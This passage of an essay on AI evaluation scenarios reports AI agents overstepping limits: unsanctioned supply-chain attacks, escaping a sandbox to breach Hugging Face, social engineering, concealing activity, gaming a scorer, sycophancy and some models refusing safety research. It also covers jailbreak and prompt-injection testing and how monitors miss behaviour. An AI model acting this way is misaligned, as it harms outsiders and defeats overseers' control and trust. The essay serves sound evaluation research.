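Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, which contained weaknesses for the model to find and link together, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and that AISI expected it to hold out for some time.

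GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results are better evidence for the second route to OpenAI's Critical level than anything Irregular found, because a model had to work out an attack on a whole hardened network.

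AISI's verdict was worse than Irregular's, and the newer model can't be the reason, since GPT-6 Astra beat the range too. The reason may be the kind of target. A company network has many possible ways in, and an attacker needs only one, while a single well-protected program has far fewer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy was easier because a set-up error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching. The head start can't have been enough by itself if GPT-5.6 Sol had it as well. The missing security team is a bigger problem. In another set of Irregular's challenges, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded at evasion 51% of the time.

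Zero Energy therefore did not test the one skill in that set at which Irregular had found almost no progress. Adding active defenders might make the success rate much lower, but a model that needs only five hours may finish before anyone responds. AISI would have to write that scenario to find out.

### The honeypot and the supply chain

The two most similar tests concern what Astra does without permission. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model attacks a target to capture a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI then planted a second copy of the flag in a honeypot, a tempting target meant to reveal who will attack it, on nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Nothing blocked the model from trying, and reaching the honeypot took about as much work as one of the benchmark's easier problems.

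GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. When OpenAI repeated the comparison on a slightly updated test, Sol's attempt rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero.

AISI's test also involved a hard hacking exercise and a boundary that the instructions left vague. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI built the test after AI systems had attacked real outsiders during cyber evaluations. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that the intended target uses. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would do this to an open-source project unrelated to its task.

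Other AI models simulated the whole environment, including the software project and its maintainers, so nothing real was at risk. The internet connection appeared to have been left on, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how AISI started the model partway through the task and gave it a summary of supposed earlier work, like those that long-running agents write when their memory fills up. This let AISI study the later stages of a long task without running all of it each time.

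In its attacks, Astra wrote malicious code and invented identities to submit it. It sometimes sent harmless contributions first to win the maintainers' trust, and in some runs it argued against correct security reviews.

OpenAI's system card gives AISI's result as 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), AISI's own report later that month put full attacks at 29.2%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the later figure may come from revised scenarios or new runs, and the two figures shouldn't be read as a trend.

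### Opposite rankings

AISI and OpenAI disagreed about whether Astra behaves better than its predecessor, as well as about how often it misbehaves. The table compares the two models on six tests. The percentages measure different things in different tests, so only the comparison within each row means much.

| Test | Who wrote the scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the honeypot | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
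| Works around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Tries to get past a second AI model that has blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Does something on a coding task that a user would strongly object to | Nobody: OpenAI reused its staff's past tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifies data in simulated research | Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception | 36% | 0.17% |
| Carries out a full supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

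Astra does better than the other model on the first five tests and much worse on the last. This reversal suggests that something in the scenarios affects the two models differently, because a test that was simply harsher would have made both look worse without changing their order.

Apollo is independent and its result agrees with OpenAI's, so a lab's bias toward its own model doesn't fully explain the difference in findings. AISI's own results for Astra also changed with the scenario. It found frequent attacks in one scenario but no sabotage in another, where Astra did AI safety research inside a simulated company.

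One possible explanation is Astra's training. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in a range of training tasks, though it says it didn't build any to match the honeypot. The company chose both what to train against and what to test, so both the training and the tests could miss a kind of misconduct that its staff hadn't thought of. AISI's scenario came from outside OpenAI and would not share that gap. If this explanation is right, it is a strong argument for having an outsider write some of the propensity tests.

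Astra's suspicions about the tests could also have produced the reversal. In the honeypot test, Astra often considered in its written reasoning whether OpenAI had made the task impossible on purpose, and suspecting a trap would give it a reason to behave. In AISI's test, it often considered that the environment might be simulated, which may have made attacks seem harmless. AISI acknowledges that its evidence would be notably weaker if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation. It adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds.

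Apollo had the same difficulty. Astra showed signs of detecting that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days with the model, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Several other differences between OpenAI's honeypot and AISI's simulation could matter:

- The honeypot was a working piece of software close to the task, while AISI's targets belonged to imaginary strangers on the internet.
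- OpenAI counted attacks on two planted services, while AISI's scenario left the model free to choose its victim.
- In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission, but the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement.

The automated reply is open to criticism. Astra tried to ask permission in 81% of the runs, according to the system card, and in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A person would probably have said no, and a scenario that included one might have produced far fewer attacks. But many customers leave agents to work unattended, so AISI's version may be closer to how people use them.

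OpenAI and AISI could narrow down the explanations by swapping tests and running both on the same version of the model. If Astra still ignored the honeypot and attacked the software projects, they could rule out the tester's identity as an explanation. To address Astra's suspicions, they would also need environments that are harder for it to recognise as tests.

OpenAI partly does this by reusing real tasks. It took 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, replayed each conversation up to the last step and let each model continue from there. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's flagged cases, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without explicit permission in the conversation. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching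 for credentials, which is weak evidence for AISI's result. But employees would not ordinarily give a model an impossible hacking exercise, so even a very large sample of their work could miss the behaviour AISI found.

### One more sentence of instructions

AISI also changed its own scenario while keeping the model and testers the same, which makes this the cleanest comparison. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. In the later report, AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told the model plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

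These changes are far larger than the three-point difference between types of harm in Feffer and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is imperfect because Feffer and colleagues reworded the attacker's instructions while AISI reworded those of the model under test, but a scenario writer decides the wording of both.

Either version of AISI's test could be called the fair one. OpenAI could argue that an employee who hasn't been told the limits will sometimes overstep them, and that the explicit version measures obedience better. AISI could reply that users often forget to state limits, and that nobody should have to tell an agent not to deceive strangers into accepting malicious code. AISI's argument seems stronger to anyone worried about accidents, but the 4 attacks in 49 runs remain a problem for both arguments. If a system card gave only one of the two rates, readers would get a very different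 picture of the model depending on which rate it was.

### Refusals under two policies

The biology safeguards also have two sets of results. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra gave a safe response to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97.0% of the dual-use ones. In SecureBio's tests, which used the BioTIER prompts, Astra refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse.

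Missing filters can't explain SecureBio's lower figure, because SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, while OpenAI's figures cover the model's responses alone. The difference in success criteria probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI counts responses that are safe under its own policy, while SecureBio counts only refusals, including answers with no real substance. A cautious, partial answer could therefore meet OpenAI's criterion but not SecureBio's. In assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers a model doesn't refuse vary a great deal in risk, so the remaining 17.1% is not a count of dangerous answers.

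Both testers agree that Astra is safer than Sol, which refused 66.2% of SecureBio's harmful requests, and that Astra is slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Readers can use either set of results to see whether the safeguards have improved, but they have to decide whose list of forbidden requests to trust before judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

Scores for resisting hidden instructions also depend on who wrote the attacks. In OpenAI's automated test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold improvement. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public contests and estimated the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would work. That chance fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, roughly a threefold improvement. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses it in the evaluation, so Astra may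 have had more practice against that kind of attack.

The testers' own skill should have mattered most in the search for jailbreaks. The four private firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added defences against those jailbreaks.

The in-house search had more inside access than the firms did, and one part of it used an estimated 200,000 chip-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip, just to run the model under attack. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own discoveries would have met the criteria it set for the firms, or whether the firms began before or after the new defences were in place. The firms may therefore have failed because of strong safeguards, less access, a smaller budget or a stricter definition of success.

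OpenAI's account of outside safeguard testing for Astra covers SecureBio and these four firms. AISI, which had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, isn't among them.

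## Failures that no written scenario had asked about

AISI built its supply-chain test for Astra after an accident in one of its own evaluations. In July 2026 it ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an old cyber range with a new one. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. In ten of the runs, an agent also targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI had not written a scenario about that, and its success criterion, capturing the flag, could not have revealed it. AISI found out because a security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

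UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

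Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. That is a poor estimate of how often one agent working alone would do this, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts in public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Sol also reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

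### What AISI had not told the agents

UK AISI's prompt named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. But it did not tell them how they were allowed to use the internet, or forbid social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack). AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* blamed ambiguities about internet access on organisations that had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

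AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the task only by going outside its scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents did the same when they had all the instructions they needed.

Clearer limits would probably have prevented many of the attacks, as they did in AISI's later simulations with Astra. A rule forbidding anything not explicitly allowed would have covered deceiving software maintainers without anyone having to think of that danger first. Even a good rule can fail if the model misunderstands its surroundings. In a separate incident at Irregular, testers told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of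 the exercise.

The AI Security Institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It is also adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. By 1 October, it had made the three changes it had promised, to internet access, monitoring and test design, and could resume most of its evaluations. The network controls can stop an agent from reaching a stranger's project whatever it would do there, so they don't depend on anyone predicting the next failure.

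### The attack on Hugging Face

The other incident that July began inside OpenAI, where its agents were working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI later used to make its honeypot test. The agents had no direct internet access, but could install software through a shared internal server running a program called Artifactory. They exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code in 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

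The benchmark contributed to the problem. No model has solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and some are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised by storing notes on the Artifactory server. A scenario writer who includes an impossible task by mistake is therefore also testing what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly.

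OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned during six days at the company. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

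OpenAI (2026) first said the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had discovered how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it.

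METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had. If METR is right, hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to get around a success criterion that did not exist. Scenario writers usually treat the criterion as a way of measuring behaviour, but here the agents' guesses about it also influenced their behaviour.

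METR's account has limits. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could examine and had the right to redact non-public information, although METR says the report notes every important redaction. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks:

- On 12 May, an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file.
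- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests two days later.

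By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. People had observed much of the behaviour before the attack, but OpenAI had no clear rule for how to respond. It is now writing rules that specify responses to particular kinds of misbehaviour.

Better scenarios for release testing might not have helped, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A scenario writer who considers only what customers might do with a finished product will miss harms that occur during development.

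### An update that felt slightly off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT for most users. It began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that none of the evaluations it used to approve releases had tracked sycophancy. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had indicated that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. OpenAI later admitted that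 this was the wrong decision.

These testers were skilled enough to notice that something had changed, but they had no scenario to measure the change. If OpenAI had asked them to present the update and the previous version with twenty bad plans, such as putting their savings into an obviously hopeless business, they could have compared how often each version approved. Instead, they could only offer a vague concern against favourable figures. In the formula for coverage and skill, *u*, the share of flaws that testers find outside their scenarios, was above zero, but OpenAI's launch process gave such findings too little weight.

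OpenAI could also have avoided the mistake without a new scenario, by delaying the launch until someone had investigated the testers' concern. It has since promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to add sycophancy evaluations. The first promise is more useful against unfamiliar failures, but it can also block a harmless change that experienced testers happen to dislike.

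OpenAI's launch tests did not cover sycophancy, although researchers had known about it for years. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues measured how often models gave the answer a user would probably prefer, given the user's stated views. OpenAI had also discussed the risk internally.

### Exploring without a target

One remedy is to give testers time to use a model without assigning them a particular harm to look for. The GPT-4o testers noticed the change during this kind of use, and a lab can arrange more of it at little cost. But it suits chatbots better than agents. A tester using a chat window for an afternoon would not have seen 1,200 agents set up a message board, which took thousands of long, unsupervised runs on shared equipment.

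For agents, the nearest equivalent is to let them work on ordinary tasks and then examine everything they did, including the parts that don't affect the score. Anthropic did this after Claude reached real systems during tests run by an evaluation partner. It searched a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

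This is reassuring about unauthorised internet access, but the search would have missed an agent that did something harmful without going online. Whoever tells the software what to look for makes a choice much like a scenario writer's. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this breach, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different incident.

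OpenAI also plans audits to look for kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests don't cover. These could help if the auditors are free to report anything that seems strange, as the GPT-4o testers did, and if somebody is required to respond.

### Turning incidents into tests

Real incidents are a good source of scenarios because nobody can dismiss them as far-fetched. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) rebuilt AISI's July evaluation as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 in it again. As in the original incident, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

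Other companies' models behaved similarly in the rebuilt scenario, so the behaviour was not peculiar to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model suspects that the scenario isn't real. This partly answers the objection that Astra's attacks in AISI's simulations might not count as evidence.

Using incidents in this way depends on people reporting them. The AISI case is publicly listed in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1633*. To rebuild the test, scenario writers elsewhere would also need details of the prompt, the tools and the network, which usually means that the responsible organisation must publish an embarrassing account of its own mistakes. METR acknowledges that while drafting its report it worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders to investigate in future, and that this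 affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. Scenarios based on voluntary disclosure will probably cover too few of the incidents that labs most want to hide.

Ordinary use is a larger source of test scenarios, and OpenAI's benchmarks already draw on it. It would have worked well for sycophancy tests, because users encountered sycophancy within days. But it would have helped much less in predicting the attack on Hugging Face, since customers don't usually run thousands of copies of an unreleased model on impossible hacking tasks.

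### How Petri builds a scenario

AI models can also write scenarios. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues built it so that researchers could test an idea about a model's behaviour in minutes instead of spending weeks building an environment.

In the bank example, a researcher might want to know whether an AI agent that pays the suppliers would hide a serious mistake. Petri would work roughly as follows:

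1. The researcher writes a seed, a short instruction in ordinary language. It might be: "The model handles payments for a small bank and discovers that it has sent £40,000 to a fraudster. See whether it conceals this from its manager."
2. A second AI model, the auditor, plans a scenario from the seed. It writes the instructions that the model under test will receive and invents tools for it, such as an email account and a payments ledger.
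3. The auditor plays everyone and everything else. It writes the manager's messages, and when the tested model looks up a payment, it makes up the ledger entry.
4. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something different, perhaps making the manager angrier or giving the model a chance to delete the record.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the finished transcript and scores it for deception, sycophancy and many other kinds of behaviour.
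6. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and decides what to investigate next.

The researcher wrote two sentences specifying the harm and a little of the case. The auditor wrote the rest of the case, including the manager's character and the opportunity to destroy evidence. The judge then applied a success criterion that people had written in advance.

### How much depends on the seed

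Fronsdal and colleagues tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds covering a wide range of situations. In some transcripts, models reported apparent wrongdoing by the organisations they worked for, so the team wrote further scenarios to study this. Whether a model reported wrongdoing depended heavily on how much freedom to act the scenario gave it and whether the organisation's leaders were involved. Models sometimes tried to report conduct that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

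The results suggest that Petri can find behaviour in more detail than its users specified, but that small choices in the scenario can change how often the behaviour appears. Similarly, in an experiment by Feffer and colleagues, rewording a program's instructions changed how often its attacks worked. Anthropic later released Bloom, a related tool that generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour. It advised users to publish the full seed configuration with their results because different seeds produce different evaluations.

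None of this measures how much coverage depends on who writes the seeds. To find out, researchers could ask several groups to write equal numbers of seeds, run them all on one model with the same auditor and judge, and count the distinct problems that each group's seeds revealed. The experiment would take little work, because a seed can be written in a few minutes and the remaining steps are automated.

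UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which also built on Petri, tested whether three of Anthropic's models would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research. The scenario was designed to test for secret sabotage, and the testers learned about the open refusals because they read what the models did as well as checking whether they failed the test.

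A lab could also have an AI model write the seeds, which would make it easy to produce thousands. Perez and colleagues used models to write 154 sets of test questions in 2022. But someone would still have to tell the model what sort of seeds to write. A model asked for dangerous situations may also return the ones people have written about most often, in which case coverage would grow more slowly than the number of seeds.

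In the July incidents, models acted on things that no scenario writer had planned. The agents at OpenAI exploited previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model at Irregular attacked a site whose name happened to match a fictional one. Simulation is weaker here. In Petri, the auditor invents the ledger, the network and the people, so the tested model can find only the opportunities that the auditor provides. Real equipment contains unplanned flaws and coincidences, which make testing on it both more informative and more dangerous.

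### Could better scenarios have caught them?

People who favour investing in scenarios can argue that all three failures support their case, because someone could have written the right scenario each time from evidence that was already available. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute reported on 21 July 2026, a week before it discovered its incident, that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI had watched its agents misuse a server in May. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for more than two years before the GPT-4o update.

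The testers also learned quickly. AISI published its simulated supply-chain test of Astra two months after its own incident. OpenAI built a test of whether models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, it found that the tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. A scenario based only on the commercial product could therefore easily have missed the problem.

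This is a strong argument that such failures can be foreseen, but a less convincing one that the writers would have foreseen them in time. In hindsight, a note asking for a missing file looks like the start of an attack on another company. But in May it was one oddity among an enormous number of training runs, and a scenario writer would have had to pick it out from all the oddities that led nowhere.

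A new test may also catch only close copies of the failure that inspired it. Astra never attacked OpenAI's honeypot, but it attacked simulated strangers when AISI gave it a different opportunity. AISI found this with a better scenario, which it thought of only after an alarm had gone off and a maintainer had refused a suspicious piece of code.

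## Giving the scenario and the test to different bodies

A fifth position on who should write the scenarios is that no single body should both write the scenario and run the test. AISI wrote the scenario in which Astra attacked strangers' software, and it also built the simulation, ran the model through it and decided what counted as an attack. OpenAI did the same for its honeypot test. Either body could have unintentionally steered its scenario towards the result it expected.

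The best argument for this rule is that testers tend to write scenarios they can easily test. A firm with a good cyber range will think of harms it can simulate there, and a lab with a week left before launch will think of harms it can test in a week. A separate writer can start from the harm. For example, a fraud investigator who doesn't have to build the test has no reason to choose a fraudulent email to a clerk over a phone call just because the email is easier to score.

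Dividing the work also leaves a record of which scenarios were not run. If one body orders twelve scenarios and another runs nine, readers can ask what happened to the other three. When a lab drops three ideas from its own list, the system card usually doesn't mention them.

But the rule is too weak if taken literally. AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards satisfied it, because AISI made the attacks and OpenAI supplied the list of requests, but this let OpenAI choose the questions for a test of its own model. To be useful, the rule needs a second condition, that the company under test doesn't write the scenario. Three older testing systems meet these two conditions to different degrees.

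| System | Who writes the scenario | Who runs the test | Who knows the scenario beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| European bank security tests | A threat-intelligence provider proposes several, and the bank chooses among them with the authority's approval | A red team | The two providers, the authority and a small group at the bank, but not the bank's defenders |
| US nuclear plant security | The regulator | The regulator, using mock attackers from the industry | Plant security staff know the general threat and the date, but not the plan of attack |
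| US bank stress tests | The central bank | The central bank | Everyone, because the central bank publishes it |

### Bank security tests in Europe

The Bank of England began commissioning security tests based on threat intelligence in 2014, under a scheme called CBEST. The European Central Bank (ECB) followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU. Such tests are now compulsory for many of the EU's most important financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Regulation Tomorrow (2025) explains that these firms must have one at least every three years and that the ECB is the responsible authority for the largest banks. The detailed rules that the European Commission (2025) issued follow TIBER-EU closely, so the two can be described together:

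1. The bank appoints a small control team, which manages the test and keeps it secret from everyone else at the bank. The team proposes which critical functions to test, such as payments.
2. A threat-intelligence provider studies who attacks banks of this kind and how. It also looks at the bank as an attacker would, searching for leaked passwords and for details about staff and suppliers.
3. The provider proposes attack scenarios. The control team selects at least three, after the red team has advised on which are feasible, and the authority approves the choice.
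4. The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that the later stages still get a test.
5. Attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses.

The provider's report connects the two jobs. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on these reports, it describes the chosen scenarios and gives the red team its starting point. The red team still has plenty of room to use its skill, because the scenario might name a criminal group, its methods and its target without specifying which of the bank's employees to deceive.

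DORA lets some smaller institutions use their own staff as the red team, but even they must get their threat intelligence from outside. European lawmakers therefore considered outside threat intelligence more important than outside testers.

The bank still has considerable influence. Its control team selects the scenarios, and the bank hires both providers, who may hope for more work. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) reduces the temptation to choose easy scenarios by giving no pass or fail. A bank that learns of a weakness has to fix it but doesn't lose its licence.

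The ECB warns that a test attack on live systems could crash them or expose data. The whole process also takes 10 to 12 months, according to *The Role of Threat Intelligence Providers in TIBER-EU tests* (2020) by QuoIntelligence, a company that sells the threat intelligence. The results are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often a provider wrote a poor scenario or a bank chose an easy one.

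### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design basis threat", the attack that every nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. The public version includes well-trained attackers in one or more teams, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and their weapons are secret, but plant security staff with clearance can see these details and prepare for them.

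The NRC stages mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years. Its inspectors work out which equipment attackers would have to destroy to cause a radiation release, then plan attacks that stay within the design basis threat. Mock attackers from the industry carry out these attacks against the plant's guards. The guards know the date in advance, partly because the plant needs other guards to provide real security during the exercise.

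The NRC has authority over the threat, but the industry has still been involved in shaping it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the design basis threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NRC staff had dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. The GAO thought this made it look as though the threat depended on what companies considered reasonable to defend against, rather than on what attackers might use.

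In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired Wackenhut to manage the mock attackers, although Wackenhut also supplied the guards at nearly half of the country's nuclear plants. Its attackers could therefore be testing their own colleagues. A 2005 law requires the NRC to mitigate such conflicts of interest.

A leak can ruin a test even when the scenario is good. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant run by the Energy Department rather than the NRC, guards did suspiciously well in a 2003 exercise. The department's inspector general found that two of them had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand.

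### The Federal Reserve's imaginary recessions

Each year the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and calculates whether the largest American banks would survive it. It specifies the paths of 28 variables, including unemployment, house prices and interest rates, then applies its own models to data from the banks. The result helps determine how much capital each bank must hold.

The Fed both writes the scenario and runs the test, which breaks the basic rule. The system still meets the second condition, because the banks don't write their own scenarios. This also means every bank faces the same scenario, so readers can compare the results, much as they can when AISI gives the same cyber tasks to models from several labs.

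A central author can still choose the wrong scenario. In the Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates stayed very low or fell. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was not yet subject to the Fed's test, so the scenario didn't cause the failure. But a bank with the same weakness could have passed the test, however good the Fed's models were. The Fed has since run additional scenarios with rising rates.

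A stress test can miss serious risks if its scenario stays the same for too long. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing an older test, which their regulator had written into its rules, until shortly before the government had to take them over in 2008.

Banks have also fought over how much of the test they may see. The Fed kept parts of its models secret, arguing that full disclosure would help banks game the test. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and the following October the Fed proposed to publish its models and asked for comments on the next year's scenarios. This openness lets people find mistakes, but also gives banks more chances to argue for a milder recession in the scenario.

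In both American systems, results can cost the companies money, and the companies have tried to influence the scenarios. Labs would have the same reason to influence scenarios written by an outside body if the results could put a model over a capability threshold. The European tests avoid some of this pressure by having no pass mark, but a lab needs one to decide whether to release a model.

### What the new AI laws leave to the labs

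The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused.

The code names four systemic risks that every developer that signs it must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks. They then write the scenarios for each risk, decide how many they need and how detailed to make them, and set their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable.

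The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the developer looks for qualified evaluators early enough and can't find any. The developer may still write the scenarios itself. Under DORA, the smaller institutions that may use their own red teams must have the scenarios written by outsiders.

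California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, intervenes less. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks and how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

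Legislators in both states have therefore written part of the list of harms and left the concrete cases and the success criteria to the labs. Their lists leave out many harms. For example, a model that helped a thousand fraudsters steal £40,000 each would do far less than $1 billion of damage, even if all the thefts counted as one incident.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Since October 2026, outsiders working inside labs have been able to take part in some of the choices that the law leaves to labs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch failures like the attack on Hugging Face.

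Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The main exclusions are customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it has the final say on what belongs in them.

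OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table draws mainly on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

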